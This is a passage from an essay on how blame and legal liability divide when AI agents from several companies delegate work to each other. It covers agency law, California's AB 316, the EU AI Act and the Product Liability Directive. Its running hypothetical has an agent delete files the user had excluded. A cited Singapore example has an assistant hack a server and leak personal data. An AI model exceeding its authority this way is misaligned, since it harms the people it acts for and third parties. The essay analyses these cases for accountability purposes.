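2. stop and ask the person at the start of the chain for renewed authority.

If B had reached a firebreak before it delegated to C and had chosen the first option, B's company would owe the employer the full $10,000, whatever C did. Tomašev and colleagues call this liability "non-transitive", which presumably means that B's company couldn't tell the employer to collect from C's company instead.

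Such a promise could cost far more than the work. If one clean-up in 1,000 causes a $10,000 loss, B's company would need to charge an average of $10 per job to cover it, while all the model calls in the earlier cost example cost about 35 cents. The company might reasonably decline and choose the second option.

In that case, B might ask, "May I use another agent to delete files unopened for a year?" The employee could easily agree, assuming the exception still applied, and B's company could then argue the employee had authorised the deletion. The firebreak would have turned the employee into a moral crumple zone. To prevent this, the harness should show the original request next to B's proposed message and ask for approval only at important points. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter firebreaks for irreversible tasks, so the best place for one in the shared folder is probably just before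 the deletion.

### Who pays

B can't accept liability in any practical sense, because a model owns nothing. B's promise to insure the employer is worth something only if B's company authorised the promise and has the money to honour it.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that whoever takes on a task should first place a deposit with a neutral party. The task counts as successful unless the delegating party challenges it within a set period and puts up a matching deposit. If the two sides can't settle the dispute automatically, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money.

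A deposit works best for errors that people notice quickly. If the auditors don't ask for the files until months later, the period for a challenge may have ended. Under the proposal, a late discovery still lowers the reputation score of the agent responsible, but it doesn't return any money. The employer would then have to bear the loss or claim on an insurance policy that covers late discoveries. To set a fair price for that cover, insurers would need to know how often agents lose restrictions, which is another reason for companies to measure it.

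### Whether forwarding can discharge responsibility

A's company might say that A only passed the request on. The argument against this defence has four steps:

1. A's company owed the employer a clean-up that followed the employee's request.
2. A had the same permissions as B, so it could have done the work itself.
3. A's company built a product that sends such work to B.
4. Choosing a different way to do a job doesn't cancel the duty to do it properly.

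If all four are true, A's company is still responsible after A forwards the request. Equal permissions matter for the second step because, if B alone had been able to open the folder, A's company could say that it had no alternative.

One objection is that permission doesn't imply ability. A might be a weaker model, so sending the job to B might have been the careful choice. That could clear A's company of blame for forwarding the job, but the company would still owe the employer a proper clean-up, just as a builder who hires a skilled electrician still owes the customer working lights.

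Another objection is that the argument applies too broadly. The employee could have deleted the files by hand but chose to use A, so by the same reasoning the employee hasn't discharged any responsibility either. This seems correct but not a problem for the argument. The employee still has to answer for whether the tool was suitable and the request was clear, and both were.

The argument shows that the sender remains responsible, but not that it is the only responsible party or deserves most of the blame. B's company can become responsible without making A's company any less responsible. The employer could release A's company by agreeing to deal directly with B's company. The two suppliers can't arrange this by themselves, because A's company owes its duty to the employer.

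### When another company's agent ignores a clear instruction

Suppose instead that B copies the exception word for word, but C deletes the marked files anyway. C's company is the main candidate for blame. If both companies signed a record of the message, C's company can't claim it never received the exception.

B's company may still be at fault. It could have given C permission to delete only the 370 unmarked files. If it knew that C sometimes ignored exceptions, it should have expected this result. But if it chose a supplier with a good record, limited C's permissions as far as the system allowed and gave a clear instruction, it seems blameless.

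The duty to repair the loss is a separate matter. The employer should still be able to claim from A's company, which can claim from B's company, which can claim from C's. If C's company is bankrupt or its contract limits what it owes, B's company has to bear the rest. Although B's company had no way to see inside C, it knew that when it chose C, and it could have asked for a deposit or proof of insurance. The employer had no such opportunity. But if the employer insisted on using C, the employer should bear whatever C's company can't pay, because B's company didn't make that choice.

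### Whether an AI system could be responsible

The rules above assign responsibility only to people and companies. Tomašev and colleagues sometimes write as if agents could be responsible too, saying that an agent is accountable for all of any task it accepts. But they also say that current agents severely lack the capacity for moral decisions.

A defender of AI responsibility could compare an agent with an organisation. Philosophers disagree about whether organisations can be moral agents, but Thompson points out that society can fine or condemn them either way. They could also argue that models respond to moral reasons. When Köbis and colleagues reminded models that false reports were dishonest, the models carried out fewer requests to cheat.

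Critics can reply that a fine works on a company because the company has money and the people inside it suffer the loss and can change what they do. C's owner would pay any fine on C. Responding to reminders is also weak evidence of moral understanding, since a model can respond just as readily to a hostile instruction on a web page.

Matthias distinguishes two things people mean when they call someone responsible. One is that the person should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs. C can produce an explanation for the deletion, but that explanation may not describe what led to the command. The other is that it is appropriate to resent or praise the person. Resenting C seems pointless if C loses nothing by it.

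*Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, reproduces a 1979 IBM slide that says "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore must never make a management decision. That conclusion is too strong if a person or company agrees to answer for the computer's decisions, but the slide is a useful warning against letting an agent act when nobody has agreed to answer for what it does.

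The strongest practical objection to blaming C is that its company might then escape blame. Players in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment avoided some punishment even when they delegated the decision to a die, and an agent that can apologise would probably make a more convincing scapegoat. If future AI systems could own property or suffer from a penalty, the case for holding them responsible would be stronger. Even then, the companies that deployed them would remain responsible, for the same reason that A's company remains responsible after A forwards a request to B.

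## What the law requires and whom it holds liable

An employer that wants $10,000 for the auditors' files needs a legal claim as well as a good moral argument. Neither California's law on AI defences nor the EU's AI Act sets out how to divide a loss among companies whose agents delegated to one another. A court would have to rely mostly on older rules about agency, negligence, defective products and contracts.

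### The rule on subagents

Agency law covers people (agents) who act for others (principals), such as an estate agent who sells a house for its owner. US courts often consult the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of this law written by legal experts. Section 3.15, included in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to do work that the agent had agreed to do for the principal. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. The subagent also becomes an agent of the principal and owes the principal duties directly.

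An agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, given what the principal has communicated. Apparent authority depends on what an outsider reasonably believes because of something the principal did. Kolt (2025) explains in *Governing AI Agents* that agents generally may not appoint subagents. The two usual exceptions are when the agent reasonably believes that the principal consents, and when an emergency forces the agent to protect the principal's interests but it can't reach the principal.

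Suppose A, B and C were human contractors. Clearing out old files isn't an emergency, so A would need a reason to think the employer consented to A delegating to B. If the employer had hired A knowing that A routinely passed work to others, that would probably be enough. A would then answer to the employer for B's conduct, and B would answer for C's. This is close to the rule from the previous section that whoever delegates answers for everything downstream.

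Agency law also distinguishes an agent's ability to act from its authority to act. The employer's software let all three agents delete any file in the folder, but the employee's exception limited A's and B's authority to the 370 unmarked files. If B were human, telling C to clear out every old file would have disobeyed an instruction, which section 8.09 of the Restatement forbids. A human C would have a good defence, because C reasonably believed that the employer wanted all 400 files deleted. Kolt notes that an agent must interpret instructions reasonably and may sometimes have to ask for clarification, so the auditors' marks could weaken that defence if C saw them.

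The employer could in principle approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. According to Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II*, ratification requires the principal to accept the benefits knowingly. An employee who thanked A for finishing the clean-up, without knowing that the 30 files had been deleted, wouldn't have ratified the deletion.

### Why the rule fits software only by analogy

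The Restatement's rules apply to persons, meaning human beings, companies, governments and other bodies that can hold rights and owe duties. An agent also has to consent to act for the principal, and software can't consent in the legal sense. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, states that a computer program "cannot be an agent, even when serving an intermediary function". Powell explains that the Restatement treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it.

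If C is only an instrument, it can't be a subagent under section 3.15. A court could still apply the rule's reasoning by analogy and hold B's company responsible for the tool it chose. But the analogy doesn't establish whose instrument C is. The employee, the employer and B's company could each arguably be the user, since the employee made the request, the employer set the permissions, and B's company built the software that called C.

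Scholars disagree about how much of agency law to borrow. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue against applying it directly. They treat it as a list of harms, such as agents exceeding their authority, that engineers should prevent through software interfaces and training. Kolt finds the law useful for identifying problems but doubts that its usual remedies will work. Bonuses and penalties address an agent's motives, but AI agents often fail because they lack competence. Penalising C wouldn't have put the exception back into B's message, although making B's company liable could give it a reason to improve its software.

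Gervais and Nay, in a white paper from Stanford's CodeX centre, propose letting courts attribute an AI's conduct to developers, deployers, integrators or users without making the AI a legal person, according to Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*. Their framework gives five factors for deciding when to treat that conduct as intentional, including how far the system departed from what a human directed. The framework is not established law, and its factors don't determine how to divide liability among several companies.

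The companies are legal persons, so agency law can apply to them directly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let job applicants pursue discrimination claims on the theory that Workday, which supplied screening software to employers, had acted as the employers' agent. By the same reasoning, A's company could be the employer's agent and B's company a subagent. The employer would have to show that each company agreed to act on its behalf and under its control. An ordinary software subscription may not meet that test, and a supplier's contract may expressly deny an agency relationship.

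### Decisions about chatbots and agents

Courts and tribunals have already held companies responsible for what their software tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a passenger asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but another page on the website ruled out claims after travel. He bought full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused his refund claim.

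In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the website over another. It treated the chatbot as part of the website, so it didn't need to decide whether software can be an agent.

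Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including chatbots. The tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", a phrase that news reports often attribute to the airline.

The decision would make it hard for A's company to deny responsibility for A. But it comes from a small claims tribunal, the passenger sued only one company, and the tribunal didn't consider whether anyone else should share the cost. Air Canada didn't supply evidence of the reduced fare, so the tribunal inferred that any such evidence wouldn't have helped the airline and accepted the passenger's figure. A tribunal might draw a similar inference against a company that didn't produce B's message to C and didn't explain why.

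In the United States, a mother sued Character Technologies and Google over the death of her teenage son, who had used Character Technologies' AI companion. In 2025, the judge let most of her claims proceed and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. Observer notes that the claims against Google also went ahead, although Google hadn't run the chatbot, because the complaint alleged that it had contributed technology and support. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on these points. The case suggests that a company that supplies technology for a chatbot run by another company can't count on an early dismissal.

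The most prominent ruling on agents so far, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, concerns access to computers. Perplexity's browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its users, and a lower court had ordered the company to stop offering this. On August 4, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the order. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court held that when a user gives the assistant a task, the user, not Perplexity, has "accessed" Amazon's computers. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win under the federal and California laws on computer access. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls it the first federal appeals court ruling on how those laws apply to agents.

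A court applying this reasoning to the shared folder might find that the employee had accessed the storage service through C. That would matter if the storage service complained of unauthorized access, but nobody disputes that the employee was allowed in. The finding wouldn't settle who was careless or who has to pay for the damage. None of these cases involved a chain of agents from different companies.

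### What California's AB 316 rules out

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The bill became law on October 13, 2025, and took effect on January 1, 2026.

AB 316 bars defendants only from blaming an AI's autonomy. AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, shows that they may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and may point to the fault of any other person or entity. Business groups had feared that courts would read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI behaved, but the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) records that late amendments clarified which defences and evidence remained available. The committee also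 found no case in which a defendant had successfully blamed an AI's autonomy.

In the shared-folder case, AB 316 would bar B's company from arguing in its defence that B generated the wording autonomously. The company could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the omission, that C should have detected the auditors' marks, or that the employer was careless to allow deletions without approval or a backup. The employer would also have to prove its case, and AB 316 doesn't give it a new right to compensation.

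The wording leaves some doubt about who used which agent. B's company developed B, and arguably used C by sending it work. If A's company didn't know that C existed, it is less clear whether A's company also "used" C, and it might try to argue that somebody else's AI had acted autonomously. A court could reject that argument because A's company set the chain in motion, but the text doesn't say so.

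### Logs and oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logs and human oversight for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops or commissions a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work.

| Article | Who owes the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically throughout its life |
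| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can understand, monitor, override and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign trained overseers who have authority to act, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Other EU or national laws, particularly on data protection, can change the six-month periods. Claude Code keeps transcripts for 30 days by default, which would be too short if those transcripts were a high-risk system's only logs.

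Most office work falls outside these rules. High-risk systems include those used for certain purposes in recruitment, education, credit and law enforcement, and those that serve as safety components in some regulated products. Deleting old files from a shared folder isn't on the list, so the employer would have no duty under these articles to log C's deletions. If A, B and C were ranking job applicants instead, the duties would normally apply.

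The high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and in August 2027 for regulated products, but an amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, respectively. The change took effect on July 27, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

For high-risk systems, Article 12 requires traceability suited to the system's purpose, with enough recorded events to identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Even for these systems, it doesn't require a copy of every message between agents. A provider could argue that a record of which agent started which is enough, but that record would leave out the message to C in which B dropped the exception. An employer that needs the text of messages should ask for it in its contract.

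Article 14 requires more than an approval button. Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, and the design must help them stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too readily. A prompt that shows only a line of code would be weak evidence of compliance, although the Act doesn't specify how many risky actions a reviewer has to catch. The experiments described earlier suggest that a competent person with full authority can still approve most risky actions.

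### When the system picks an agent as it runs

The division between provider and deployer works best when somebody decides in advance what goes into a system. Suppose assistant A ranks job applicants for an employer and picks model B from a public directory to check their qualifications. A's company is the provider of the recruitment system, and the employer is its deployer. B's company may be the provider of a general document checker that it never meant for recruitment. It isn't obvious whether B has become part of A's system or A's company has become a deployer of B.

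Under Article 25, a company that changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A's company could become responsible for B in this way when A starts using it to assess applicants. The article also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with suppliers of its tools and components, covering the information and technical access it needs from them. Some free and open-source suppliers are exempt. A can't negotiate such an agreement in the seconds before it sends B a message, so the simplest way to comply would be to let A choose only among suppliers that have already signed one.

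Providers and deployers have to keep only the logs under their control, so every company in a chain may comply with the logging duties while nobody holds the full trace. Srinivasan, in a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, adds that the deployer may not even know which agents worked on its behalf, in which case it wouldn't know whom to ask for the missing logs.

A breach of the AI Act can lead to a fine, but the fine wouldn't go to the employer or to a rejected applicant. They would have to seek compensation under other laws.

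### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write it into national law, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. National courts will apply it under their own procedures, so details such as how to request evidence may differ between countries.

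The directive treats software as a product, whether a customer installs it or reaches it over the internet, but exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. It also covers components, including digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. If a defective component makes the product defective, the injured person can claim against the manufacturers of both. This applies when the product's manufacturer connected the component, or authorised or agreed to someone else connecting it.

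That rule could apply to an agent that A picks while it is running. If A's company built A to call outside agents, the employee's lawyer could argue that the company had authorised the connection to B. The company would reply that it never approved B specifically. The directive's text seems to support the employee's argument if the company designed the system to make such choices, but courts have not yet decided this.

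The employer couldn't use the directive to recover its $10,000, because only people can claim, not companies, and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. If the employee had also kept irreplaceable family photographs in the folder and had told A to leave them alone, the employee could claim for any financial loss, because the directive covers the destruction of private data. The employee would still have to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect.

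### How missing logs can cost a defendant

Injured people usually can't see inside the product they are suing over, so the directive helps them obtain evidence. If the employee presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence in its possession, with protection for trade secrets. What happens next depends on the state of the logs:

- If B's company has the message to C but refuses to disclose it as ordered, the court must presume that the product was defective.
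- If B's company never saved the message, it has nothing to disclose, so that presumption may not apply. But the court must presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the loss, if the employee faces excessive difficulty in proving it because of technical complexity and can show that it is likely.
- If the law required the log for safety reasons, the employee could argue that its absence is itself evidence of a defect. This works only if the requirement was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, and the AI Act's logging duty covers only high-risk systems.

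The company can try to disprove each presumption, and a good log may be its best evidence. If C's company had saved the instruction it received, it could show that the exception was already missing. Without that record, it would have little more than its own account to explain the deletion. A company that avoids keeping logs for fear of incriminating itself therefore takes a considerable risk, particularly if a company further up the chain has kept a copy of what it sent.

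If several companies are liable under the directive, the injured person can collect the full amount from any of them. That company can then seek compensation from the others. A contract between the companies can affect how they divide the cost, but it can't take away the injured person's claim.

### The shared folder with one supplier and with three

The table compares the employer's position when one outside company supplies all three agents with its position when three companies supply one each.

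| Rule | One supplier | Three suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The employer claims against the supplier, up to any limit in the contract | The employer has a contract only with A's company |
| Negligence | The employer shows that the supplier was careless somewhere in the chain | The employer shows which company was careless |
| AB 316 | The supplier can't blame the agents' autonomy | The developers can't blame autonomy, but they can blame one another |
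| AI Act's high-risk duties | Don't cover this clean-up | Don't cover this clean-up |
| Product Liability Directive | Doesn't cover the employer's files | Doesn't cover the employer's files |
| Evidence | One company can hold the whole trace | Each company holds part of it |

If one company supplies both B and C, the employer doesn't need to prove which was at fault, because that company promised a clean-up that followed instructions. The contract is likely to be the difficult part. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a major AI provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. If a court enforced such a term, the employer might recover nothing even with a perfect log.

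With three suppliers, the employer would still naturally start with its contract with A's company. If that contract caps A's company's liability at $500, the employer has a reason to pursue B's company for the other $9,500. The employer probably has no contract with B's company, so it would have to sue for negligence. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) lists the elements of a negligence claim as a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between them. Many US courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and it isn't certain that deleted files would count as damaged property.

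In May 2026, a working group convened by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a discussion paper on similar problems. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* recounts one of its examples, in which an AI personal assistant has to sign its user up for a class at midnight, but the server holding her data is down. The assistant hacks the server and leaks other people's personal information. The company that built the model may never have heard of the company that ran the server, so it is hard to say that one owed the other a duty of care.

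Foreseeability is easier to establish, because a defendant needs to have foreseen only the general kind of harm. By that standard, the loss of the exception was foreseeable, for the reasons given in the previous section. B's company is in a weaker position on this point than the model's builder in the Singapore example, whose agent caused harm in a new way.

The directive would protect the employee's family photographs better than the auditors' files. The employee could claim against the single supplier, or against any of the three companies that was liable, without needing to know how the companies had agreed to divide the cost. This is rather odd, because the same mistake might lead to compensation for a personal photograph but not for a document that cost the employer hundreds of dollars to replace.

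### Gaps between existing doctrines

Srinivasan argues that lawmakers have assumed a single AI system with an identifiable developer, deployer and user. When A, B and C come from different companies and choose one another as they run, no person has decided to combine them. She identifies problems with three existing doctrines.

The component parts doctrine in US product liability law generally protects the supplier of a sound component from liability for a defect in the finished product. It rests on the assumption that somebody chose the components and assembled them. A's company never chose C, so a court would have to decide whether the company can be the assembler of a product that was assembled automatically. This difficulty may be smaller than it seems, because A's company did choose to build a product that delegates to outside agents, and a court could treat that choice as the relevant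 design decision.

Respondeat superior, the rule that makes employers answer for their employees, requires a principal who authorised the agent. Srinivasan argues that authorisation fails when a chain crosses company boundaries. She states the rule too strictly, because she requires the principal to have authorised the specific act. Under the Restatement, an employer is liable for work within the scope of employment, whether or not it approved each step. The better objection is that C isn't anyone's employee, and B's company doesn't control how C's company runs its software.

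Courts can also hold several wrongdoers liable for the same harm, but they need to know what each contributed before they can divide the cost. Without a record of each handoff, the employer can't show where the exception disappeared. Srinivasan considers this the central problem, and the shared folder supports her view. Her claim that exchanges between agents are typically unlogged is too broad for chains inside one product, where the software may save every message, but it fits better where several companies are involved.

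### Three ways to divide the bill

Srinivasan recommends that regulators require a log of every handoff that records the agent, its developer, its instructions and its output. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity that links it to a developer. She suggests three possible rules for who is liable for the loss but does not choose among them.

Suppose a court decides that A's company was 30% at fault, B's company 60% and C's company 10%, and that B's company is bankrupt. The rules would then divide the $10,000 as follows, ignoring any contractual limits:

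| Rule | What the employer can collect |
|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $10,000 from A's company or C's company |
| Proportional fault | $3,000 from A's company and $1,000 from C's company |
| Presumption against the developer of the orchestrating agent | $10,000 from A's company, unless it can shift responsibility to the others |

Joint and several liability protects the employer if one supplier goes bankrupt. But it can be harsh on C's company, which could have to pay the full $10,000 despite bearing only 10% of the fault, and might then recover only $3,000 from A's company. Small suppliers might refuse to take work from agents they don't know, or buy insurance and raise their prices. California already applies joint liability to financial losses when several defendants are at fault, so a new law there would mainly need to clarify when a company is at fault for what happened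 in a chain of delegation.

Proportional fault is fairer to C's company but leaves the employer to bear $6,000. It also depends on percentages that a court may be unable to justify. The attribution methods described earlier often miss the decisive step, and identifying that step doesn't establish how much of the fault belongs to each party. If the logs are missing, proportional fault mostly benefits whichever company has the least evidence against it.

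A presumption against the orchestrator's developer gives the employer an obvious company to sue. It also gives that company a strong reason to keep logs, since it would need them to rebut the presumption. For long chains, this makes the presumption the most promising of the three. But the proposal doesn't define the orchestrator. A started the chain, while B gave C the faulty instruction, so both fit the description. When the assistant is the employer's own, the employer may have written the orchestrating software while another company trained the model. A law would have to specify which of them is the developer.

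Another objection is that a presumption might favour large companies that can supply every agent themselves, because they would avoid disputes with outside suppliers and could offer customers a simpler promise. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by letting A's company recover quickly from a supplier whose signed logs show the mistake. A large company that supplies all three agents would still have to pay for its own errors, so its advantage would mostly be lower legal costs.

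Compulsory insurance would deal with bankruptcy more directly. Keith reports that a panel in Washington in October 2026 discussed an insurance scheme for catastrophic AI risks, modelled on the US law on insurance for nuclear accidents. Such a scheme seems excessive for lost office files, but ordinary liability insurance could serve the same purpose on a smaller scale.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026. According to Dickinson Wright, it would expose both the builders of agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack something. It is only a bill, and it wouldn't cover a deletion that the employee had permission to make.

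### Official guidance on agents

Governments have also begun to publish guidance. In January 2026, Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which Srinivasan describes as the first government framework specifically for such systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative the following month. It has made agent identity and authentication a research priority, and a NIST concept paper discusses how to adapt existing identity standards to agents.

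These efforts address part of the evidence problem. A common identity standard would help the employer find out that C was involved and which company supplied it, but it wouldn't preserve the message from B. Srinivasan points out that no law yet requires companies to build this kind of traceability into chains of agents.

Companies also have little incentive to keep such records voluntarily, since a record that explains a failure can also show who is to blame. Observer expects the pressure to come from large customers, much as insurers and buyers pushed aviation to keep maintenance records. An employer can already require A's company, by contract, to use only suppliers that save every task message, to hand over those messages after a loss, and to accept responsibility for the suppliers it chooses. The employer should also check any limit on damages, because an indemnity (a supplier's promise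 to cover certain losses) is usually capped and doesn't stop outsiders from suing the employer.
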